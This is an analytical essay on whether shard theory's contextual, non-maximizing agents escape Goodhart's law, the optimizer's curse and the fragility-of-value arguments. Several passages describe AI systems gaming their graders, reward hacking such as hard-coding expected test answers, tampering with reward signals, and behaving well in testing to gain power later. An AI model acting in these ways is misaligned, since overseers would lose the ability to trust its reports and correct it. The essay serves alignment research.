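# Whether agents that do not maximize, and whose values depend on context, escape Goodhart's law and the fragility of value

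## The arguments that a powerful maximizer goes wrong

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. According to several of the field's classical arguments, a powerful agent whose goal is nearly right would produce terrible results, because it would steer towards situations where its goal and its designers' wishes diverge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed many of these arguments from the 2000s on, partly with ideas from economics and statistics. Since 2022, proponents of shard theory, chiefly the researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, have objected that the arguments apply only to agents that maximize a single objective, and that people and trained neural networks do not. They think a mind has many learned values, each of which influences decisions only in some situations. Whether their objection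 succeeds depends on the assumptions behind the classical arguments.

### Agents, objectives and proxies

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which is normally probabilistic. A chatbot's policy, for instance, gives each possible reply to a question some probability. An objective is a standard for scoring what the agent does or brings about, and a utility function is an objective that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, decision theorists work with expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

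A maximizer is an agent that picks the available option that scores highest on one fixed objective. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which "just chooses whichever action leads to the greatest number of paperclips" (Yudkowsky 2009, *Value is Fragile*). A proxy is a measurable or specified stand-in for what someone wants, such as exam marks for learning.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers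 and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls this reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

"Maximizer" could refer to the training algorithm or to the policy it produces. The training algorithm pushes reward up, but the policy may or may not be an agent that looks for the highest-scoring option. Much of the dispute over shard theory depends on whether it is.

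A policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. That is the reason Bista (2026) gives, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for adding a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of the distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). With only two possible outcomes, where the reference policy gives the first outcome probability q and the new policy gives it probability p, the formula is

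KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose a chatbot gives long answers half the time and short answers half the time, and training raises the share of long answers to 90%. The KL divergence of the trained chatbot from the original is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits with logarithms to base 2). If the trained chatbot always gave long answers, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (exactly 1 bit). The divergence is larger when training favours behaviour that was rare in the original. If the original gave a long answer only once in a thousand times, always giving one would mean a divergence of 6.9 nats, and if the original never gave one, the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, not whether the change is an improvement or a disaster.

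### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers more broadly to the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes the proxy. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the number of lines an even worse measure of productivity than it was before.

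Scott Garrabrant argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that Goodhart's law covers at least four distinct mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple formal model of each. Garrabrant's summary illustrates each mechanism with a basketball example, usually with height as the proxy for ability.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is a noisy measure of the true value. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. Selecting for height also selects for things that make people tall but not good at basketball. In the simplest model, the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is their sum. A candidate with a proxy score of 4 then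 has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of the score is error. The candidate with the highest score is still the best one to pick. Garrabrant calls this mechanism the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid.

Extremal Goodhart is worse for a maximizer. The link between height and ability holds over the range of heights people normally observe, but fails far outside it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant gave a toy example with numbers in *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* (2017), a post that he later replaced with the taxonomy. Let the proxy be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let the true value equal the proxy everywhere except at 1,000, where it drops to 0. Proxy and true value correlate almost perfectly. Someone who picks at random from the hundred highest proxy scores gets a true value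 of about 940 on average, while a maximizer gets 0. This happens because the example puts its one bad point at the highest proxy score. Garrabrant expects something similar outside toy examples because worlds with an extreme proxy score are rare, so they can be bad without spoiling the correlation that people saw beforehand.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller and notices that basketball players are tall will not grow by practising basketball. This problem requires an intervention, so it does not arise when someone only chooses among existing cases by their scores.

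Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with aims of its own. If scouts choose players by height, aspiring professionals may lie about theirs. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation and behind the worry that an AI system might behave well during testing to win power that it would later misuse.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and ranks the alternatives by these estimates. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the winner tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to win if its value was overestimated. In their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates are unbiased and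 normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average rises to about 1.5 with ten alternatives and 3.2 with a thousand. Noise does more damage when some options are noisier than others.

In that case the analyst loses nothing by the mistake, because all the options are equally good. Arbital gives an example in which the mistake does cause a loss. An agent can take any of ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and it estimates their values with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and it estimates their values with a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

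The highest of five normal estimates lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking good action has an estimate of about 10 + 2 × 1.16 = 12.3. A bad action beats this if its estimate is more than 0.32 standard deviations above its true value of −20. The estimate for a single bad action is below 12.3 with probability 0.63, so all five are below it with probability 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 0.10. The maximizer therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten. The estimate for the action it picks averages 99, while the true value averages −17. An agent that picked at random would average −5.

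Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The analyst starts from a prior belief about how good options generally are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. In the ten-action case, the true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15. An analyst who knew this, and knew how noisy each estimate was, would cut a bad action's estimate of 96 to about −3 and leave a good action's 12.3 at about 12. This analyst would still pick the top-scoring option, but would almost always get a good one. The harm in the example therefore comes from picking the top score while ignoring the errors in the estimates. Arbital answers that the prior and the estimates of noise can themselves contain mistakes, and that a search through a very wide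 space of options will tend to find them.

Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's Curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. Suppose that people have values V and give an AI system a utility function U as a proxy for V. An agent that optimizes U will tend to select options where U is higher than V, because such options are over-represented among those with the highest U. A more capable agent searches more options and so finds more of these, including ones created by minor flaws in U that a weaker agent would never have reached. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens, and Garrabrant offers a counterexample there. If U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest U is still the best strategy and yields a very high V.

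### Edge instantiation and the fragility of value

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal to be extreme and unintended. The standard example starts with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He suggested that simple machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then hard-wire what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognition of expressions would be better than a human's and would "certainly not be fooled". He added that he had moved on from the idea anyway.

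Yudkowsky gave Hibbard two answers in *Magical Categories* (2008). The first is that a set of photographs of smiles and frowns fits a huge number of concepts, some of which include molecular smiley faces, so accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which concept the machine has learned. The second is that even a perfect detector of human smiles would not solve the problem, because smiles are a proxy for happiness. A weak AI system could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well, but a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

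An agent that maximizes the number of faces makes each one as small as possible, because that yields the most faces from a given amount of matter. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, makes the general point that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care about one of those variables. A maximizer gives up some of an unscored variable whenever doing so gains it a little more of a scored one, and it continues until nothing is left to give up. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* applies this to an agent that optimizes for as much human safety as possible and so drives human freedom to zero.

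The fragility of value is Yudkowsky's claim that a future optimized for slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth. His best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time.

### Where the arguments assume a maximizer

The arguments rest on different premises, though they are often presented together as if they shared the same ones. They differ most in how much they assume about the agent.

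| Argument | Premises stated openly | Does the agent maximize? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law, in Manheim and Garrabrant | The decision-maker cannot act on the goal directly and uses an imperfect proxy. Someone selects by the proxy or intervenes on it. | Not necessarily. The basic model admits every state that scores above a threshold. |
| Optimizer's curse, in Smith and Winkler | Value estimates contain errors. The analyst ranks options by the estimates and takes them at face value. | Yes, over the options on the list: the analyst chooses the one with the highest estimate. |
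| Goodhart's Curse, in Arbital | The utility function diverges from true values somewhere. The agent is powerful enough to search a very large space. | Yes. The agent looks for very high values of its utility function. |
| Edge instantiation, in Arbital | Intelligence does not by itself bring good goals (the orthogonality thesis). Human values are too complex to specify in full. | Yes, by definition: the claim concerns the maximum of the agent's utility function. |
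| Fragility of value, in Yudkowsky | Human value has several dimensions, and the loss of a single one can empty the future of worth. Other minds will not come to share human values by themselves. | Not in the headline claim, but yes in the argument about boredom. |

Of these arguments, the fragility claim is the hardest to classify as depending on maximization or not. In its headline version, Yudkowsky refers only to a "goal system" that has not inherited human morals in detail, which need not be a maximizer. But when he explains why a mind without boredom would repeat itself for ever, he writes about "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers", which would explore only as much as is efficient and then keep exploiting the best option found so far. They repeat themselves because they seek the best option and also lack the value of boredom. He also says that the full defence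 of the claim is spread across most of his earlier essays, so this passage alone cannot show that all his arguments for it depend on maximization.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, by contrast, the decision-maker accepts any state above a chosen cut-off rather than looking for the best one. A higher cut-off means stronger selection, and accepting only the top-scoring state is the limiting case. The regressional and extremal effects they describe can appear at any cut-off high enough to matter. They add that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

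Arbital's entry on edge instantiation defines the problem in terms of a maximum, but it also argues that an agent can have the problem without maximizing overall if one stage of its thinking optimizes strongly. It supports this with a story about filling a cauldron. If that is right, showing that an agent as a whole has no single objective is not enough to show that it is safe from extreme solutions.

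So "maximize" covers at least three assumptions: that an agent uses a proxy to select fairly strongly among options, that some part of it searches for a top score, and that the whole agent serves one fixed objective. Shard theorists deny that the third holds for people or trained networks. If they are right, which classical conclusions still hold for such agents, and in how strong a form?

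## The case that contextual values escape these arguments

Shard theory is an account of how people and neural networks come to have values. Turner, on his blog TurnTrout, dates it to early 2022, when he and Pope decided that the classical arguments were seriously flawed. They think that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations become active again in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an overview from the same year, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar sets off inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens the computations that moved the lollipop there, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for the next bright red disc he sees. Over the years, many small rules like this link up into larger circuits, the contextual values that Turner and Pope call shards. Turner suggests, for example, that people probably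 care more about friends they can see, because they did most of the relevant learning in their friends' company. The overview acknowledges that it has no good explanation of why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, and that the theory will probably fail, though its rivals have little support either. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, asked whether superhuman AI would look like ruthless optimization or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

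### Values that steer a search

In *Alignment Allows "Nonrobust" Decision-Influences and Doesn't Require Robust Grading*, Turner (2022) uses "value" to mean a certain kind of influence on decisions. Someone who values doing well at school has something in their head that, in a range of situations, favours actions and plans leading to learning, good grades and the like. A policy is a function π: C → A from the set of mental contexts that matter for decisions (C) to the set of actions (A), and a value is part of the circuitry that computes π.

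Turner imagines a liking for candy that consists of a few thousand small rules, and he writes out three of them:

- If candy is at the centre of the visual field, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current half-formed plan makes candy look obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A person would still like candy if they lost the third rule, or if that rule had a hunger threshold of 14 or responded to "sweets" instead. But if a flower took the place of candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry, so Turner does not think every error is harmless. He argues that an error in one rule does not make the agent seek out situations where the error takes effect. The maximizer in Garrabrant's toy example chose the one number where the proxy was wrong, but nothing leads the candy-lover to the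 one situation where a rule misfires. Turner also relays a warning from the researcher Charles Foster that contextual values have a corresponding weakness. Training may instil the right influence in one context without making it active in another where the designers want it.

Turner calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. To maximize, an agent needs a number, or at least a ranking, for every option. The second candy rule takes in a situation and changes what the person is likely to do next, but it doesn't rank possible futures. One could get a number from the circuit, say by measuring how fast its output neurons fire, but searching for the fastest firing would probably find something that overexcites the neurons and has little to do with candy. Turner admits that the complaint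 is a bit pedantic, since people who talk of maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as they can by what they care about.

The type error does not prove much by itself. Any consistent pattern of choices maximizes some function, even if that function just assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The argument depends on whether some process in the agent searches for high values of a function that can be wrong. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs*, describe an agent that has a humanlike diamond shard and searches all possible plans for the one that makes the shard fire most strongly. They expect this agent to make objects that activate its concept of a diamond more strongly than diamonds do. Contextual values therefore don't protect an agent if another part of it searches exhaustively for whatever activates them most.

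Turner thinks that ordinary minds contain no such search. In Turner's phrase, values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". When a person who values candy makes a plan, for example, the value affects which ideas come to mind and which of them the person pursues or drops. The person may look hard for candy, and change the world a good deal, without trying to find the thought that would most excite their liking for it.

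He adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking will try to avoid anything that would fool its values. One of his examples is a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself, then while he is elsewhere, his other values will keep him away from the house. An agent can avoid trains of thought in the same way, because its values also influence its decisions about what to think about next. Suppose an AI system values making diamonds. It could improve its methods of synthesis, or it could search so widely through possible plans that it ended up simulating hostile superintelligences, which would trick it into believing that some useless plan yields diamonds. If it foresees that the wide search would lead to fewer diamonds, it will work on synthesis.

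This step relies on the agent's foresight, though the agent need not recognize every bad plan. Turner quotes a proposal by Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, in which an agent uses a fallible evaluator to approximate an ideal utility function. The agent can predict that the plan "search widely and do whatever I rate highest" would turn up plans that it overrates, and so rate the search itself as a bad idea. Turner likes the proposal but sees no need for the ideal utility function. Awkwardly for Turner, though, Hebbar's agent is cautious because it knows its evaluator makes errors, and an agent with one fixed objective could know this about itself too. If so, this part of his argument applies to any agent with that knowledge, whether or not its values are contextual.

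Shard theory also has to be right about real networks, and Turner has reported one result that counts slightly against it. He had believed that a language model's truthfulness depends partly on how strongly the situation activates a "truthful mode". If so, a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity, should be able to strengthen that mode. With the first version of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, such vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by more than 10%. With the second version they did no better than well-chosen prompts, and the project ended. Turner called the result "slight negative evidence" against shard theory in an entry dated 30 January 2025 on a page where he lists his mistakes. "Slight" seems fair, since a method can fail for many reasons. A commenter replying to a later forum question, *What should we think about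 shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, accepted that the theory describes people and current language models fairly well, but called its conclusions about alignment largely wrong.

### The child who wants approval and the child who wants to work

Turner argues mainly against a design he calls grader-optimization, in which one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans and cares only about getting a high score from another part, the grader. Turner and Baker explain it with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. They imagine that she can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, which they call value-child, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which they call evaluation-child.

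At first both boys study. Evaluation-child chooses plans using a mental model of his mother, which rates each plan for hard work and for good behaviour and adds the two ratings. As he gets cleverer, he finds faults in the model. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym teacher rate a little too high, and he begins to put less effort into work. Much later he discovers that if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million, when a good plan usually gets 8 or 9. Value-child discards any plan in which he expects not to work hard, so he has no reason to look for the symbols.

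Turner (2022), in *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, tells a speculative story about value-child's first day at school. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, he predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in maths, so he walks away. He plans by comparing predicted results, but his goal is to pay attention in class. Rating the plan highly would be a by-product. Similarly, a man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, whether or not it turned out to be fun.

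Grader-optimization describes what a trained agent wants, not how its developers trained it. The problem can arise even if the actor doesn't tamper with a physical grader. For example, if plans are graded by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after thinking for a while, the actor would still look for plans that would have fooled him.

Turner and Baker think that the design fails for every goal, including petting dogs, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe. If a clever enough actor can fool the grader even on these goals, the complexity of human values is not the cause. They also reject the common hope that judging plans is easier than inventing them. It may be easier when the inventor is honest, but this actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of its own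 level, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He gives no calculation for these personal estimates. He makes an exception for a grader that gives full marks only to a few actions that its designers wrote down beforehand. The actor can't exploit such a grader, but the designers also learn nothing from it about how to reach a goal.

The parable is a little unfair to evaluation-child, because his mother gave him a stand-in for what she wanted, while value-child received the real thing. Turner says he is only pointing out that one kind of motivation can express good behaviour and the other cannot, not deriving good behaviour from the assumption of good values. This leaves open how a developer would produce value-child. For diamonds, Turner proposes taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects them. He finds this story plausible but admits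 that it has open questions. He expects small differences in the resulting value to do little harm, as with two diamond fanatics who like different colours.

In 2022 Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not make AI systems seek reward for its own sake. He held to that prediction in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, but withdrew one argument for it. He had assumed that a system would form its main values before it had any notion of reward. But language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Partly for this reason, and partly because a model may copy the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI, he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He also now thinks someone could easily make a language model prioritize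 reward on purpose, but he still expects that this will not happen spontaneously.

In the essay he separates seeking the reward signal itself from finding unintended ways to complete a task, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the program. He puts almost all the cheating that researchers have observed in the second category. A comment on the forum version makes this distinction somewhat less clear. The commenter thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closer than earlier models to wanting to maximize how fully it solved the task, and that "the task" was closer to the reward than to what people intended. The commenter also thought o3 wanted this only in certain kinds of coding work. Such a model would value something close to an evaluation, but only in some contexts, a combination that the example of the two children does not cover.

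### How the error grows with the number of plans

Turner does not claim that value-child is immune to the optimizer's curse. As far as he knows, nobody can avoid the curse completely, but its severity varies. If he is grumpy while considering the second of three research directions, he may wrongly reject it, but he does not expect the mistake to kill him. He also concedes that other people can fool value-child. Someone who controlled what the boy saw could probably make him lazy. A correspondent writing as tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. Turner agreed that value-child could make this kind of mistake.

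Even an agent's own shards can mislead each other. Turner imagines someone whose taste for luxury leads them to justify buying a golden laptop by focusing on how it would stimulate the economy, which appeals to their altruism. He guesses that such motivated reasoning would disappear once an agent was smart enough for its values to bargain with each other. Throughout, he denies that value-child deliberately looks for errors.

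The size of an accidental error depends on how many plans an agent compares and on how its errors vary. Suppose, as in Smith and Winkler's simplest case, that all the plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the average error, in standard deviations, in the estimate for the plan that looks best. Extreme errors are much more common in the heavy-tailed column than under a normal distribution, because the chance of an error greater than x shrinks only about as fast as 1/x³.

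| Plans compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 155 |
| 1 trillion | 7.1 | 15,600 |

Turner's choice between three research directions belongs above the table's top row, and a brute-force planner belongs far below the bottom row. If the planner can take any of ten actions at each of a hundred steps, it has 10^100 plans to compare. If the errors were normally distributed, the winning plan's error would still average only about 21 standard deviations, because it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Comparing a huge number of plans becomes catastrophic when a few of the errors are enormous, as with the blackboard symbols that score 10 million. So Turner's case depends on value-child comparing fewer plans than a brute-force planner does, and on those plans seldom including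 anything like the symbols.

Both could change as an agent becomes more capable. Turner imagines Nate Soares of MIRI objecting that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner answers that an AI system that cares about diamonds will not want to get "smart" in a way that deludes it, since it would end up with fewer diamonds. This answer holds only as far as the system can foresee which improvements would delude it.

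### Turner's pseudocode

Turner has sketched a planner for an agent like value-child in a few lines of code, which he says leave a lot out. The agent starts with the plan of doing nothing. Its world model, the part that predicts what will happen, works out the consequences of the plan, and a function called diamondShard turns those consequences into a number. The world model then proposes five changes to the plan. The agent predicts what a change would lead to and accepts it if diamondShard gives the new consequences a higher number. It goes on like this until it finds no further improvement and then carries out the plan, which may include running another kind of search. (The published code has a slip. It scores the old plan where it should score the changed one, and so would never accept anything. Turner's comments in the code make his intention clear.)

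In a plain sense this is still a search against an evaluation, because the agent keeps whatever raises a single number. The function diamondShard is active in every situation and assigns a number to any consequences, although under Turner's definition a value need not rank anything. Any protection must come from how the agent finds its plans or from what it scores.

The agent improves one plan bit by bit and never compares all possible plans, but this can still be a strong search because small gains add up. Suppose a plan has 100 parts, all versions of a part are equally good, and the agent's estimate for each version has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Each proposal replaces one part at random. After 5,000 proposals, the agent has tried about 50 versions of each part and kept the one that looked best. It overrates each of these by 2.25 on average, so it overrates the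 whole plan by 225. The total error for a random plan has a standard deviation of 10, so the agent's error is 22.5 standard deviations above the mean. If it had instead picked the best-looking of 5,000 random plans, its error would be only 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. It would have to draw more than 10^100 random plans to match the error of the step-by-step search.

A large error of this kind can be harmless. If the versions differ as much in true value as in error, half of each apparent gain is real, and the plan's true value rises by about 159. The agent then overestimates a very good plan. But if a few proposals contain enormous errors, a planner that accepts every apparent improvement will accept those too, so working in small steps does not make the agent safe.

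It makes a difference that the agent scores plans by predicted diamonds, because a plan to tamper with diamondShard then gets a low score as long as the world model correctly predicts that tampering makes no diamonds. This resembles an older idea, which Turner quotes from a summary by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent has a motive to modify a reward box if it tries to maximize the box's future output, but sees no advantage in doing so if it judges possible futures with the box as it is now. Turner says that his own point goes further, because evaluation-child also judges possible futures directly and still goes wrong. The child judges them by his mother's rating, which can be raised by tricks that have nothing to do with hard work.

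However, scoring predicted diamonds does not protect the agent against mistakes in its world model or its concept of a diamond. If it mistakes another crystal for diamond, a plan to make that crystal scores as well as a plan to make diamond. How much harm this does depends on which changes the world model proposes. Turner expects the plans an agent normally considers to be far from the ones that would fool it badly, as they are for a person. If he is right, the agent can keep looking for improvements for a long time without much harm. But the code does not specify how the world model generates its proposals, so this part of the argument is an assumption that the code cannot support.

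Some mismatches between an agent's values and human wishes would not be errors from the agent's point of view. Turner reports that someone argued to him that an agent guided by its shards is, from the human perspective, searching for plans where the shards and human wishes conflict. Turner replied that this would not be the optimizer's curse, and that people with different tastes do not generally treat each other this way. A child who likes mocha is not looking for ways mocha is worse than the latte his parent prefers. But Turner agreed that an AI system that valued paperclips would look for plans that are systematically bad for people who value love.

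### One strong ranking stage may be enough

Even if Turner is right that a mind has no single overall objective, he still has to answer Arbital's objection that one strongly optimizing stage is enough to produce an extreme result. In Arbital's example, someone tells an AI system to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace. The simplest explanation is that its utility function increases with the amount of water. The designer could forbid the system to move more than 50 kilograms of material, but it might then build other machines to do the moving. Alternatively, the designer could set utility at 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less. Suppose that adding four buckets and shutting down would succeed with probability 99.9%. Building extra machines to keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down or someone removes some water, might raise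 this to 99.99%. Because that also raises expected utility, a maximizer would build the machines and flood the workplace.

That agent still maximizes, even though its utility has a ceiling. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Both plans qualify, so some other part of the agent's thinking chooses between them. In Arbital's example, an algorithm suggests plans while minimizing disk space. If the flooding plan takes up less space, the algorithm will suggest it and the satisficer will accept it. A satisficer might even build a maximizer, since that would also be good enough. The planner in Turner's sketch is an obvious candidate for a strongly optimizing stage, because no number of diamonds counts as enough for it.

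Turner could reply that a satisficer is indifferent between the two plans, but an agent with many values seldom would be. A person filling a cauldron has reasons not to soak the floor or build machines without asking. Turner describes the strength of a candy rule by its effect on the "logits" of the next thought, which are roughly the logarithms of its odds. Suppose the flooding plan and the four-bucket plan start out equally likely. Saving disk space adds 3 to the log-odds of flooding, and a dislike of wet floors subtracts 5. The odds of flooding are then e^(−2), or about 0.14 to 1, a probability of 12%. Another objection as strong as the second would bring it below 0.1%. In an agent like this, other values can outweigh a strong preference for short plans.

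An agent's other values can restrain a preference only if the agent weighs them all together. If the algorithm that saves disk space outputs only its top-ranked plan, the agent cannot use its other values to compare that plan with the four-bucket one. It can only accept or reject the plan, and after a rejection the algorithm outputs its next-ranked plan, which may be just as strange. Arbital offers no proof that powerful agents must contain such a stage, only the judgement that one could very easily arise, especially in an agent that modifies itself. Turner could answer that a reflective agent would notice the stage and restrain it. But the agent would first have to see something wrong with the results, and an agent that had never learned to mind a wet floor would not object to a plan that caused one.

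## Whether small errors in values are fatal without a maximizer

An agent that doesn't mind wet floors is a nuisance in an office, but Yudkowsky's fragility claim is about an agent with a similar gap in its values that shapes the whole future. Besides the mind without boredom, *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind has every human value except that it sees no worth in conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious and so never enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would. In *In Praise of Boredom* he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness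 at the top of a list of the most important human qualities, and adds that people might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these.

### A claim about value and a claim about agents

Each of these cases combines a judgement about what is good with a prediction about what an agent will do. The judgement is that a future without novelty, contact with reality or consciousness would be worth almost nothing, however good it was in other ways. The prediction is that an agent whose values leave out one of these will bring about a future that lacks it. Someone can accept one and reject the other. For example, a person who cares only about pleasure might agree that the mind without boredom would replay its best experience for ever, but think this a good outcome.

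In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend something close to the claim that small errors in values are fatal, without assuming a maximizer. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth has a product of only 0.1, while a future that scores 0.91 on all ten has the same average but a product of 0.39. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* gives the example of population ethics, which is about how to compare futures with different numbers of people. A society could lose most of the achievable value by getting this wrong, either because its values were misguided or because it never took an interest in the question.

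Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best one, and "easygoing" if many do. They found it surprisingly hard to write down a plausible easygoing view. But they compare futures with the best achievable one, and a future a tenth as good might still be wonderful by present standards. Yudkowsky's claim of "almost nothing of worth" is much stronger.

People also disagree about his cases. In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a perfect life inside a machine that simulates one. Carlsmith doesn't like the idea of such machines, but he would still give up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips. He thinks losing contact with reality removes much of the value, but not all of it.

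### Two agents with slightly different values

The prediction also has a more general form, which doesn't list particular missing values. Suppose two agents, A and B, have values that differ slightly even "on reflection", meaning after each has thought its values through and resolved the contradictions. If the future is the product of very intense optimization for A's values, B should expect to find it nearly worthless.

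The closest thing to a formal argument Carlsmith has seen for such a claim is a version of extremal Goodhart. A and B mostly agree about which futures are better among those people ordinarily consider. An extreme search covers a far larger space, where their rankings supposedly diverge. B then learns nothing about how good a future is by B's standard from the fact that it is the best by A's, and should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would consider that worthless, but someone who mainly wants a universe without suffering could be fairly content with rocks or paperclips.

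Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because someone would have to explain when and why the two rankings stop agreeing. Garrabrant's counterexample with jointly normal scores showed that they don't have to stop. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of a trillion random futures by A's standard is on average 7.1 standard deviations above the mean for A and 6.4 for B, so it is also very good by B's standard. Fragility requires the agreement to fail at the very top, as it did in Garrabrant's toy example. The argument relies on the assumption that this is true of human values, but doesn't derive it.

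It also assumes that the optimization is intense, that nobody who shares B's values has any power, and that A's and B's values conflict at the extreme.

An AI system trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might pick up slightly odd versions of all three ideas. In ordinary work it would behave much like a system with the right ones. The difference would become serious if the system searched a vast space of possible actions for whatever was most "honest" in its own odd sense. Shard theorists think that ordinary minds don't search like this, and if they are right, small errors in values may well be tolerable. Pursuing values only moderately helps much less when the values are alien. An agent that moderately wants paperclips still makes a fair number of them and very little that people care about, just as people who moderately pursue human values make few paperclips.

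Whether an error in values is fatal depends partly on how much power the agent has. Carlsmith points out that people did not share one set of values before AI either, and that they live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from becoming dictator of the universe. In the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals*, under Yudkowsky's original post, one reader accepted that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise objective would probably make the universe dull, but added that this requires a single agent to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

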